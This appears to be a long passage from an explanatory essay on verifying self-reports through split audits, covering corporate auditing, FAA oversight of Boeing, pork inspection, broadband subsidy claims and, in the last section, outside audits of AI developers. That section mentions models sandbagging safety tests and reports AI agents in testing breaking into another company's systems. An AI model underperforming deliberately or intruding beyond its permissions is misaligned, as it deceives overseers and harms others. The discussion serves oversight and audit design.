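Listed companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, and most borrowers pay for their own credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. The comparison is similar to a back-check, except that neither rating is known to be right.

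After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States let companies keep hiring their own auditors but created the PCAOB to inspect those auditors. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator had testified in favour of this. The reform was closer to adding back-checks alone than to the whole Gujarat package.

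Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, examined whether the inspections made investors trust company accounts more. They measured how strongly share prices reacted to unexpected profits. For example, profits that beat expectations by a certain amount might raise a company's share price by 2% at first, but by 3% once investors trust its accounts more.

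Many other things changed after the scandals, including the rules on companies' internal controls, so the researchers used the PCAOB's gradual rollout of inspections. The PCAOB began with limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003, started full inspections of large auditors in 2004, and phased in small auditors over three years. The researchers compared large auditors' clients with foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. For small auditors, they could compare clients of those inspected earlier with clients of those inspected later.

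In both comparisons, share prices reacted significantly more strongly to unexpected profits once inspections had begun. Most of the increase was at companies that reported a profit. The researchers had expected this because investors usually treat losses as temporary and react less to them. Investors also traded more after companies filed their annual reports. The increase in price reactions was at least as large at companies exempt from a new rule on internal controls, so that rule is unlikely to explain it.

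The study measures investors' trust rather than accuracy. Investors might have reacted more strongly because they believed in the new inspections, even if the audits had not improved. In Gujarat, the back-checkers measured the pollution themselves and could show that reports had become more truthful. Gipper and colleagues have no comparable second measurement of company profits, and they do not claim that the benefits of the inspections exceeded the costs. Two of them held positions at the PCAOB, one as a research fellow and one as an economic adviser.

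Their results suggest that public inspection can make audits more credible even while the client pays, but not that it works as well as changing who pays. Random assignment would also be harder to introduce in finance, because an auditor needs time to learn a large company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning these auditors for several years at a time. An auditor with a fixed term could not lose the client by reporting bad news, and the company would not have to explain its accounts to a new firm every year.

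## Aircraft and pork: inspection shared between company and government

The Gujarat plants hired outside auditors. In American aircraft factories and slaughterhouses, the company's own employees carry out part of the government's inspection, and federal inspectors do the rest or check the employees' work. Both arrangements allow some comparison between company and government inspection, though neither started from a flagged pool.

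### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

A manufacturer can't deliver a new airliner until the aircraft has an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue the certificate itself or let the manufacturer do so. Since 2009 it has delegated such work through its Organization Designation Authorization programme, partly to reduce its own workload. According to *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA has authorised some Boeing employees to inspect aircraft, issue certificates and make engineering decisions about parts that don't match the approved design.

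Boeing pays these employees, but they act for the FAA, and Boeing has to let them work without pressure from the rest of the company. FAA managers told DOT OIG that pressure was most likely at the final inspection, because the certificate is the last step before delivery. Boeing could also submit an aircraft to its own inspectors at any time, which sometimes left them too little time to inspect it before the delivery date. DOT OIG reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported and found that the FAA had closed only 14, taking 335 days on average.

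### Why the FAA took the certificates back

In November 2019, after the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing certificates for the 737 MAX. In February 2022 it did the same for the 787, because of problems with production quality.

In August 2023, FAA officials asked to give the work back to Boeing. The official who drafted the request said that quality had steadily improved. DOT OIG analysed this official's own data and found that the average number of issues per final 737 inspection had instead risen by 0.091 a month, or almost three issues per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. The rise might reflect more thorough inspections rather than worse aircraft, but it does not support the claim that quality had improved. For the 787, the officials had only three inspections to base their request on. The FAA said it had criteria for returning the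 work but could not produce them.

In January 2024, when senior officials had not yet approved the request, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off. Accident investigators published a photograph from Boeing's factory that showed the plug closed with bolts missing in three places. Boeing had delivered the aircraft the previous October, when only FAA employees could certify that model, so the FAA's final inspection must have missed the fault, which interior panels had probably covered by then. An FAA inspection is therefore a useful but incomplete standard for judging Boeing's.

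### The alternating weeks

The FAA let Boeing certify some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again from 29 September 2025. The FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates in alternating weeks, and that inspectors freed from final inspections would spend more time watching critical stages of assembly. Some kind of trial was hard to avoid, because FAA managers who wanted to return the work to Boeing had told the inspector general that they could not assess the company's measures to prevent undue pressure until its employees were doing final inspections again.

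The arrangement lasted less than ten months. Since 20 July 2026, the FAA has allowed Boeing to issue all the certificates for both models. It based this decision on eight months of data, in which it saw "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own (FAA, 2026).

The alternating weeks amounted to a split audit in the divided form, since either Boeing or the FAA certified each aircraft. If the aircraft were alike in both sets of weeks, comparing the findings could show how much Boeing's inspectors missed relative to the FAA's.

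The FAA's announcement contained no figures, so it is hard to tell how close the "comparable" results were. Suppose each side inspected 150 aircraft and found an average of ten issues per aircraft, with a standard deviation of five. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages would be ±1.1 issues, so Boeing's inspectors could be missing at most about a tenth of what the FAA's found. With 20 aircraft on each side, the interval would be ±3.1 issues, and they could be missing almost a third. An average also counts a scratched panel and a missing bolt equally, so the FAA would need to compare serious faults separately, and those are rare.

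### How a known calendar can hide a gap

Boeing knew in advance which weeks its own employees would do the inspections, so it could have held back a troublesome aircraft until one of those weeks. There is no public evidence that it did, but the possibility makes the matching findings less reassuring.

Suppose Boeing finishes 20 aircraft every two weeks. Sixteen are ordinary and have five issues each, and four are difficult and have 15 each. An even division would give both weeks an average of seven issues. If Boeing instead moves all the difficult aircraft into its own week, and its inspectors overlook many of the issues, the result could look like this:

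| | FAA's week | Boeing's week |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aircraft | 10 | 6 |
| Difficult aircraft | 0 | 4 |
| Real issues per aircraft | 5 | 9 |
| Issues found per aircraft | 5 | 5 |

The findings match, although Boeing's inspectors missed 44% of the issues. In the earlier example, a firm that picked its own sites kept the best ones, which created a gap where none existed. An aircraft manufacturer would want to keep the worst ones, which would hide a real gap.

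Boeing could get a similar result without moving any aircraft if its mechanics worked more carefully before the FAA's weeks. Holding an aircraft back delays its delivery, so Boeing would have reason to do it only for the few with serious problems. When the FAA did all the final inspections, it made Boeing schedule them in advance. This prevents last-minute switches, but a company that knows which weeks it will do the inspections can still schedule a difficult aircraft for one of them.

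The FAA could look for signs of steering in the production records. If aircraft that had needed many repairs during assembly waited unusually long for their final inspection, and then mostly received it in Boeing's weeks, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Boeing has similar data identifying the areas, workers and shifts at its 787 assembly plant whose work needed redoing, but FAA inspectors did not ask for these data when they assessed the plant's risks, according to DOT OIG.

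Drawing lots for each aircraft only after Boeing had declared it ready would have prevented steering. The FAA could also have reinspected a few randomly chosen aircraft that Boeing had just certified. This would have turned part of the trial into the duplicate form and shown which faults Boeing's inspectors missed.

### The FAA's other inspections

The FAA now has to rely on its inspections and audits of Boeing's production, which had weaknesses of their own in 2024. It had completed more than 300 audits in three years, far more than the 54 its rules required, but inspectors chose what to examine, often in areas they already knew. They seldom came unannounced or worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, although some of the more than 6,800 processes in the final assembly of the two models take place only on other shifts. Boeing could also change the timing of tasks without telling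 them.

The FAA's audit database recorded a process only if the inspector found something wrong with it. Without a record of the processes that passed, the agency could not calculate a violation rate or tell which processes nobody had ever checked.

Boeing disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases of noncompliance that the FAA handled in the 2021 to 2023 financial years. The FAA waives civil fines for accidental violations that a company promptly discloses and corrects, which keeps *r*, the cost of reporting, low. The 63% leaves out every violation that neither Boeing nor the FAA found, so it doesn't measure Boeing's detection rate.

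DOT OIG made 16 recommendations, and the FAA may have since corrected some of these problems. The FAA could also continue the comparison at little cost by continuing to certify one in every 20 aircraft itself, chosen at random, much like the occasional random visits Telle proposed for Norway.

### How pork plants share inspection with the government

In a traditional American slaughterhouse, federal inspectors examine the pigs before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards, and condemn any unfit to eat. In the late 1990s, the Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) began a pilot project in which plant employees sort the animals first. Five large pork plants volunteered. According to Meat+Poultry, a trade publication, these plants could run faster lines with fewer federal inspectors on them.

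Employees at these plants remove diseased or otherwise unacceptable pigs before slaughter, and unacceptable carcasses and parts afterwards. Federal inspectors on the line then examine every remaining head, carcass and set of organs. Other federal inspectors work off the line, inspecting samples of carcasses and checking that the plant follows its own hygiene and safety procedures. In 2019, FSIS made a system based on the pilot available to all plants that slaughter market hogs, which are pigs raised for meat.

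Inspectors see the carcasses only after employees have removed the bad ones they find, so this arrangement only resembles the duplicate form, in which both would examine the same carcasses. If the inspectors find nothing, the employees may have removed 50 contaminated carcasses or there may have been none to remove. Capture-recapture does not work because the two sets of findings can't overlap. To measure the employees' detection rate, FSIS would have to examine a random sample of carcasses before the sorting, keep the results secret, and see which of the bad ones the employees then removed.

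FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP) for Market Hogs* (2014) compared the five pilot plants with 21 traditional ones:

| | Pilot plants | Traditional plants |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs rejected, by employees or inspectors | 3.0 per 1,000 | 2.7 per 1,000 |
| Off-line checks per plant, 2010 | 2,061 | 1,482 |
| Chilled carcasses with *Salmonella*, 2010–11 | 0.69% | 1.35% |
| Samples with illegal chemical residues, 2012–13 | 0.15% | 0.76% |

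The first row comes closest to a split audit, because it compares rejections by employees at the pilot plants with rejections by government inspectors at the traditional ones. The employees rejected slightly more. This is mildly reassuring, but different farms supply different plants, so the pilot plants may have received sicker pigs.

### Contamination at pilot and traditional plants

Critics of the new system focused on carcasses contaminated with faeces, milk or gut contents, which can carry *Salmonella*. FSIS allows no such contamination. Food & Water Watch's *Pilot Swine Slaughter Plants with ‘Self-Inspection’ Rules* (2021) used the department's data for 2014 to 2017 and found that pilot plants had on average nearly twice as many of these violations as traditional plants of similar size. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, was suing the department over the 2019 rule at the time.

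The North American Meat Institute, which represents the industry, called the analysis "fundamentally flawed". Food Safety News' *Dueling inspection systems produce another round of competing data* (2021) reports the institute's main argument, that inspectors at pilot plants are bound to find more violations because they look at 24 carcasses, while those at traditional plants look at only 12. FSIS gives almost the same numbers, 24 and 11 carcasses a day on each line.

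This difference is large enough to explain the whole result. If one carcass in 2,000 is contaminated at both kinds of plant, an inspector who checks 24 carcasses a day will find one about every 83 days, and an inspector who checks 11 will find one about every 182 days. The pilot plant would then record 2.2 times as many violations, even though its carcasses were just as clean.

Food & Water Watch also reports that pilot plants had higher rates of violation, which the institute's argument explains only if the rates are per check. A check that covers 24 carcasses is about twice as likely to find contamination as one that covers 11, so a rate per check has the same bias as a count of violations. If pilot plants had twice as many violations per carcass examined, the difference would be real.

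The invented rate of one in 2,000 is close to the real one. FSIS reports that fewer than 5 carcasses in 10,000 were contaminated at the pilot plants in 2012 and 2013. At that rate, daily checks of 24 carcasses would find about three violations a year on each line, so one unusually strict inspector could noticeably change a plant's record.

Food & Water Watch says the department has admitted to manipulating the contamination rates in its 2014 evaluation. Although this is a litigant's account of its opponent's position, it is a good reason not to rely on the department's rates to settle the matter either.

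### Whether the plants were comparable

The *Salmonella* tests are a fairer comparison, since inspecting more carcasses does not by itself raise the percentage of samples that test positive. The pilot plants had about half the rate of the 21 traditional plants, but so few samples were positive that chance could easily explain the difference. In earlier tests, the pilot plants had lower rates from 2006 to 2009 and a higher rate in 2010, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

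The difference in chemical residues is probably not due to chance. Inspectors found nine illegal residues at the pilot plants and 115 at the traditional ones. That is about two per pilot plant and five or six per traditional plant, even though inspectors took more samples per pilot plant. But these residues include antibiotics and other drugs that farmers give to pigs, so the difference may have more to do with the plants' suppliers than with who inspects the carcasses.

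From 2006 to 2010, the rate of recorded hygiene and food-safety violations was 1.2 times as high at the pilot plants as at the traditional ones. In the later period, it was 1.1 times as high at the traditional plants as at the pilot plants. Both differences were statistically significant. In 2011, FSIS changed its information system and the set of rules it counted, which may partly explain the reversal.

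FSIS had matched the 21 traditional plants to the pilot plants by production volume, line speed and days of operation. The matching mattered for the *Salmonella* results, since the rate for all 147 plants outside the pilot was 3.05%, more than twice the rate for the 21. FSIS also reports that the pilot plants did significantly better than the 147, but that comparison mixes the effect of the new system with the effects of size and speed.

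Matching could not remove the difference between plants that volunteered and plants that did not. Managers who were confident about their hygiene had more reason to volunteer, and so did managers who mainly wanted faster lines. According to Food Safety News, one company owned three of the five pilot plants, so the results may partly reflect how that company runs its plants.

The Department of Agriculture's inspector general had criticised the pilot in 2013. Meat+Poultry reported that three of the ten pork plants with the most violation records were pilot plants, including the one with the most. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because FSIS checked pilot plants more often and chance could also have played a part. If all ten plants came from the 26 large ones that FSIS later compared, and each of them was equally likely to be on the list, three or more would be pilot plants about 27%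 of the time.

The inspector general's other criticism, quoted in Washington Examiner's *BBQ warning*, is harder to answer. In 15 years, FSIS had not critically assessed whether the new process had measurably improved food safety at each pilot plant. It could have started with the measurements of contamination and disease that a research institute took at three volunteer plants before the pilot began. FSIS used those measurements to set performance standards. Comparing the same three plants before and after the change would have kept any lasting differences between volunteers and other plants from affecting the result.

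FSIS concluded in 2014 that the pilot plants performed as well as comparable large plants and that it had no reason to end the project. A spokesperson told Food Safety News that the agency needed further analysis to determine the effect on illness and whether more plants could join. FSIS also counted the larger number of off-line checks in the pilot's favour, assuming from its studies of poultry plants that more checks mean safer meat. The industry used the extra checks to explain why pilot plants had more violations. Both arguments could be right, but the number of checks measures the inspectors' effort and doesn't show how clean the carcasses were.

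FSIS could have avoided much of this dispute when it extended the system. If ten more plants had applied, it could have picked five at random to start immediately and made the other five wait two years. All ten would have been volunteers, and inspectors could have checked 24 carcasses a day on every line under either system.

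## Rural broadband in the United States: checking reports without the companies' help

In rural broadband, researchers tested companies' reports without visiting the companies or asking for their records, whereas Boeing and the pork plants had government inspectors on their premises. The researchers checked the addresses that internet providers had certified to the regulator against the service the same providers offered to customers online.

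### What the providers certified

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the Connect America Fund in 2011 to bring internet access to rural areas where networks cost too much to build without a subsidy. In the part of the fund that the researchers studied, each provider received a fixed subsidy and had to serve a set number of addresses. It had to offer download speeds of at least 10 megabits per second (Mbps) and upload speeds of at least 1 Mbps, at prices comparable to those in cities. An address counted as served if the provider could connect it within ten business days of a request. Providers had until the end of 2020 to finish, and another year to make up any shortfall.

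Providers report the addresses they serve, and the speeds available there, to the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), the nonprofit that runs the fund for the FCC. USAC's online portal automatically rejects duplicates and locations outside the eligible areas, but it can't check whether a household could get a connection. The public version of these reports lists 6.13 million addresses, certified by 819 providers that received about $10 billion.

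### What the websites offered

In *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund in Addressing US Internet Access*, Manda, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2024) used software that enters an address on a provider's website, as a customer would, and records the plans offered. They began in June 2023 and covered 15 states and four providers: AT&T, CenturyLink and Frontier, which had received the most money, and the smaller Consolidated.

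The full dataset has about 687,000 addresses, of which 537,000 were certified. The other 150,000 were unsubsidised addresses nearby, which the researchers used to see whether the subsidy led to better plans. Where the provider had no competitor, subsidised addresses had faster plans than their neighbours in 27% of census blocks, equally fast plans in 55% and slower plans in 18%. The study's two main results come from 409,268 of the certified addresses.

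The serviceability rate, or service rate, was 55%. This is the share of certified addresses where the provider's website offered service or showed an existing customer. The compliance rate, the share where the provider also offered a plan that met the fund's standards for speed and price, was 33%. The paper sometimes describes the compliance rate as a share of served addresses only, but its figures are shares of all the addresses checked. About 60% of the served addresses therefore had a compliant plan.

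Both rates are weighted, because the researchers did not sample every area equally. They divided each state into census block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents, and aimed to check 10% of the certified addresses in each, or 30 if that was more. Small block groups therefore supplied too many of the addresses. To correct for this, the researchers calculated

overall rate = sum of (*N* × *s*) / sum of *N*,

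where *N* is the number of certified addresses in a block group and *s* is the share of checked addresses there that were served.

Suppose one block group has 1,000 certified addresses, and 90 of the 100 checked are served. Another has 30 certified addresses, all of them checked, and three are served. A simple count gives 93 out of 130, or 72%. Weighting each group's rate by its number of certified addresses gives (1,000 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.1) / 1,030, or 88%, which is a better estimate for the two areas together.

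The providers differed widely:

| | Certified addresses checked | Service rate | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 176,530 | 31.5% | 16.6% |
| Frontier | 127,860 | 70.7% | 15% |
| CenturyLink | 82,830 | 90.4% | 69.3% |
| Consolidated | 21,980 | 84.0% | 85.6% |

Consolidated's compliance rate should not be higher than its service rate, and the paper does not explain why it is. The difference is too small to affect the overall findings.

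Price was not the problem. Plans at 10 Mbps cost $30 to $55 a month, well below the FCC's limit of about $89.

The differences between states mostly reflect which provider served them. AT&T had low service rates in all nine of its states, as low as 18% in some. CenturyLink did well almost everywhere except New Jersey, where the researchers found no service at any of 980 addresses. A rate of exactly zero could mean that CenturyLink served nobody on its list, or it could come from a fault in the software or the website. The researchers might have found out which with a few phone calls to the company.

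### Testing the method

Sampling error is negligible with 409,268 addresses, so the study's accuracy depends on whether the websites were right and whether the software read them correctly.

About 111,000 queries failed, more than half of them on AT&T's website, often because the address did not appear in the site's drop-down menu. The researchers replaced these addresses with others in the same block group, which would bias the results if the missing addresses were more or less likely to have service. If every failed query had been for a served address, the unweighted service rate would be about 50% for AT&T and about 67% for all four providers. Failed queries therefore can't explain the whole gap, even on this assumption, which is the most favourable to the providers.

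The researchers counted "address not found" on Consolidated's website as no service, because the site never explicitly showed that service was unavailable. Some of those addresses may have had service but been listed under a slightly different spelling.

AT&T's service rate was higher in densely populated areas in every state except Mississippi. Random website errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern, although a website may have more trouble with rural addresses.

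The time lag is harder to deal with. The researchers started about 18 months after the subsidy ended, so a provider that built a connection in 2020 and later withdrew it would look the same as one that never built it. Manda and colleagues argue that their results are still representative because every provider should have met the standards by the end of 2021. This is a fair reason to expect service in 2023, but a lack of service then doesn't prove that a certification was false when the provider made it.

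A provider's website can also be wrong about whether an address has service, but "no service" is fairly credible because a provider loses a sale when it wrongly turns away a customer. An advertised speed is less credible because the provider benefits from exaggerating it. The study did not measure the speeds customers received, so the true compliance rate could be lower than 33% if lines were slower than advertised.

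The 33% could also be higher, because the researchers counted plans without a guaranteed minimum speed as non-compliant. 53% of Frontier's addresses had only such a plan, and some of those lines may well have delivered 10 Mbps. If we count all such plans as compliant, the unweighted overall rate rises from about a third to about a half. The 33% is therefore much more sensitive to the researchers' definitions than the 55%.

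### How the administrator verifies the reports

USAC checks the certifications by drawing a random sample of each selected provider's addresses and asking the provider for proof of service, according to USAC's *Deployment Verification Reviews*. The proof can be a customer's bill, an outside engineer's letter or an internal email that releases the address for sale. USAC also accepts a screenshot of the provider's public website, the same kind of source the researchers used. But the provider chooses which document to send, so if its website shows no service at an address, it can send an engineering email instead.

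A provider that falls short faces extra reporting and can lose part of its subsidy. In November 2021, Palmer (2021), an FCC official, wrote to AT&T that USAC's review had found the company short of its final target in Illinois and Mississippi. The researchers later found low service rates in those two states and in seven others.

The two checks differed in their standards as well as their evidence and dates. USAC asked whether AT&T had served enough addresses to meet its target, and a provider can certify more addresses than it needs. But with a service rate of 31.5%, this would explain the difference only if AT&T had certified about three times as many addresses as its target. More likely, AT&T stopped offering service at many addresses, its website was often wrong, or its documents overstated what it could deliver. The public evidence can't show how much each contributed.

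USAC checks speed separately. Its system draws a random sample of five to 50 subscribers, and the provider tests their connections for one week in each quarter and certifies the results. The provider complies if at least 80% of the measurements reach at least 80% of the required speed. For a 10 Mbps service, that means at least 8 Mbps in at least four out of five tests. The sample includes only subscribers, so the tests can't reveal addresses where the provider would refuse a new customer.

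The arrangement is a self-audit of cases chosen by the administrator. FCC Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Performance Audit over High-Cost Universal Broadband (HUBB) Portal Data* (2025) found several ways in which a provider could influence the results:

- **Replacing subscribers.** A provider could swap a sampled subscriber for another by picking a reason from a menu. USAC approved the swap automatically unless the reason was "other", which accounted for about 3% of replacements.
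- **Running very short tests.** The FCC's order describes a speed test as lasting 10 to 15 seconds, but some lasted a fraction of a second. USAC had passed 21 of 73 sampled submissions that included tests shorter than ten seconds. The auditors questioned $7.8 million in payments to those providers.
- **Relying on advertised speeds.** For 54 of 288 addresses in the verification reviews, USAC had not adequately checked the speed. In some cases it accepted offers of "up to" 10 Mbps, although the FCC's rules require actual speeds.

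The auditors also objected that USAC ignored tests of latency, the delay before data arrive, if the provider had postponed them because the customer was using the connection. Counting postponed tests would have reversed a finding of compliance in 14,173 cases among 21,928 submissions. Counting them seems too harsh, because a postponed test provides no evidence that the connection was slow. But if most of a provider's tests were postponed, the rest are weak evidence that its connections were fast.

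The FCC disputed both of the audit's main findings and seven of its nine recommendations. It replied that the 10 to 15 seconds had never been a minimum and that some valid tests time the download of a fixed-size file, though it agreed that a very short test can be a sign of improper testing. It also said that USAC already searched the results for copied data, suspiciously small variation and unusual patterns of digits. Like the warning signs in the Chinese factory data, such searches can catch invented figures, but they can't show that a provider took accurate measurements only from subscribers it picked for their fast connections. USAC has since begun to review replacements every quarter.

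Providers still run the tests themselves. USAC gave them until 15 October to certify their latest results (*Carriers Must Certify Q3 Network Test Results or Attest to No Testing*, 2026). A provider that says it has no subscribers to test must now state this formally, and USAC may check the claim.

### Visits to 83 homes and buildings in Virginia

USAC also carries out some audits on site, and these come closest to the duplicate form of a split audit. USAC's *High Cost & Low Income Committee Audit Reports Briefing Book* (2025) describes one in Virginia, where Brightspeed had taken over CenturyLink's network. An outside statistician drew a sample of 83 units, mostly single buildings, from the 55,611 that the provider had certified. Engineers hired by USAC visited these units and measured speed and latency, and USAC compared the results with the provider's own tests where those existed.

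The auditors reported no failures on speed. They rejected four units because there was no eligible building, although the report's summary mentions only two. Lumen (formerly CenturyLink), the network's previous owner, accepted one of these rejections and disputed the other three. The auditors considered two of the disputed houses abandoned because they had no electricity. Lumen replied that the rules did not require electricity, and that someone had mown the grass and paid the property tax at one of the houses. The dispute shows that a vague rule can leave room for disagreement even after a visit.

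After weighting, the four failures implied about 3,600 ineligible units across the state. Brightspeed lost no money because it had certified over 5,600 more units than it needed. In a later audit of a different provider, engineers found that nine of 124 units failed the speed or eligibility rules. USAC's *HCLI Audit Briefing Book* (2026) recommended withholding $399 a month at first.

The Virginia auditors also found that the provider had reported the wrong address for 16 of the 76 locations they visited. Virginia was not one of the study's 15 states, but if such errors are common elsewhere, some of the researchers' queries were about the wrong house.

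### What a check without cooperation gains and loses

The website study compares two statements by the same company, one to its regulator and one to its customers. It has no second team of inspectors, which a split audit requires. It also starts from the company's own list, so it can find false claims of service but can't estimate a detection rate.

The study's biggest advantage is scale. The researchers checked almost 5,000 times as many addresses as the engineers visited in Virginia. They also gave no warning, so the providers, which had certified their addresses before the study began, could not replace an awkward address in the sample or prepare it for a visit.

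Providers might be less surprised by a second study. Some of their websites already blocked automated queries, and a provider that expected a comparison could change its website to match its reports. But customers would then order connections that the provider could not supply.

Without the company's help, an outsider mainly loses access to its records and equipment. Construction records could show when the company built a connection and whether it was later withdrawn. Engineers could show whether the company could connect a house within ten days. Internal emails might reveal whether managers knew that a certification was false. Without such evidence, an outsider can identify suspicious addresses but usually can't establish what happened there.

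USAC could combine the two methods. It could query the websites for every certified address, flag those where the website offers no service, and then send engineers to random samples of the flagged and unflagged addresses. A few hundred visits would correct an estimate based on hundreds of thousands of queries. Suppose engineers visited 100 flagged AT&T addresses and found that AT&T could connect 20 of them within ten days. If the website was right about all the unflagged addresses, AT&T's estimated service rate would rise from 31.5% to about 45%.

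## Outside checks on AI developers so far

AI developers, like broadband providers, make statements about themselves that few outsiders can check. A safety claim is a checkable statement by a developer about its models, safeguards or procedures. For example, a developer may report that a model scored low on a test of hacking skill, or state that the model is below a danger threshold, that certain safeguards are in place, or that staff followed a procedure before release. Outsiders have checked a few of these claims, mostly at the developer's invitation. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of the largest developers.

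### The evidence behind each kind of claim

Test results are the easiest to check because an outsider can run the test again. The outsider needs the same model version, questions and settings, including any software tools the model could use. They also need a list of every test the developer ran, since a developer that ran ten tests could publish only the three most reassuring results.

Checking that a model is below a danger threshold is harder, because the claim is about what the model can't do. A model may fail to explain how to make a biological weapon because it doesn't know how, because its safeguards make it refuse, or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to test versions of a model without its safeguards (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Even then, the model's failure is weak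 evidence that it lacks the ability if the auditor didn't try very hard to get it to succeed.

Developers can change safeguards quickly. A developer might pass an audit in March and relax a filter in April, or give auditors a version with stricter filters than the public one. An auditor has to confirm that the tested system is the one customers use, and keep checking after the audit.

An auditor checking whether staff followed a procedure needs records made at the time, such as release checklists and notes of who approved an exception. Interviews can show whether people worked as the policy describes.

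A claim that is true of one model can also give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have research models, versions made for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an audit of its public products would probably have missed the danger.

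### What the law requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The requirement starts on the later of 1 January 2028 and 90 days after a developer first qualifies.

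The auditor checks whether the developer has published and follows a safety framework, a document that sets out how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The audit also covers the reports that the developer must publish with each new model, and its duty not to make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section of the Act, which the auditor does not have to check.

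The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. This arrangement is still closer to Gujarat's old system than to its reform, because an auditor that reports bad news can lose next year's contract.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act gives auditors no explicit right to test models or interview staff, so a lot depends on how auditors and developers interpret "reasonably necessary."

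Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. The regulator may therefore know less than the auditor about what the developer did wrong.

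Fines are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer the Act covers, and each later violation costs at most $3 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a fairly thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer could save money the first time it skipped one. But the developer could not expect to hide a skipped audit, and its reputation would suffer. For violations that are easier to hide, *p* × *F* is low even if *p* is high.

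California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose broadly similar duties on developers, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also identifies the audit as the part of the Illinois Act that the other two laws lack. The documents developers publish under the California and New York laws are mainly self-reports. California's law gives the state another source of information by protecting employees who report problems, but New York's does not include this protection.

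The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their own frameworks, which amounts to a self-audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires independent audits of certain online platforms and search engines.

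Some developers have promised outside checks that no law required. By 2025, G42 and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had each committed to commission a review of whether it follows its own framework. OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security controls. In each case the developer would hire the reviewer, as in Illinois.

### Four levels of assurance

A statement that someone has audited a developer could refer to three weeks of testing or several years of full access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell the public how much confidence an audit deserves:

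| Level | Length | Access | Estimated cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
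| AAL-3, high | Several years | Inner workings of all models; training data; internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything it can't test through ordinary queries. After three weeks, it might report that it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding is weak evidence about the company's other models, and it soon goes out of date.

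An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. Among other things, it repeats a sample of the company's own tests, much like the duplicate form of a split audit. If a developer ran 60 tests and misreported three, an auditor that repeats ten tests chosen at random has a 43% chance of including at least one of the three. It would have to repeat 38 for a 95% chance.

An AAL-3 auditor can examine anything in the company, including how it uses its computing power. If a developer's chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and its declared activities account for 80, the auditor can ask about the other 20. Nuclear inspectors look for missing material in a similar way. This check can reveal a large training run that the developer never mentioned. At this level, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit.

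AAL-4 is for situations where the auditor must assume the company may be trying hard to cheat, such as a treaty between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams inspect the company without sharing tools or sources, and other teams try to defeat the verification system. Comparing the inspection teams' findings is more informative if the teams are independent, as with capture-recapture.

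In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be by mid-2026. They judged the two higher levels not yet feasible. With enough investment, they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, though both dates were very uncertain.

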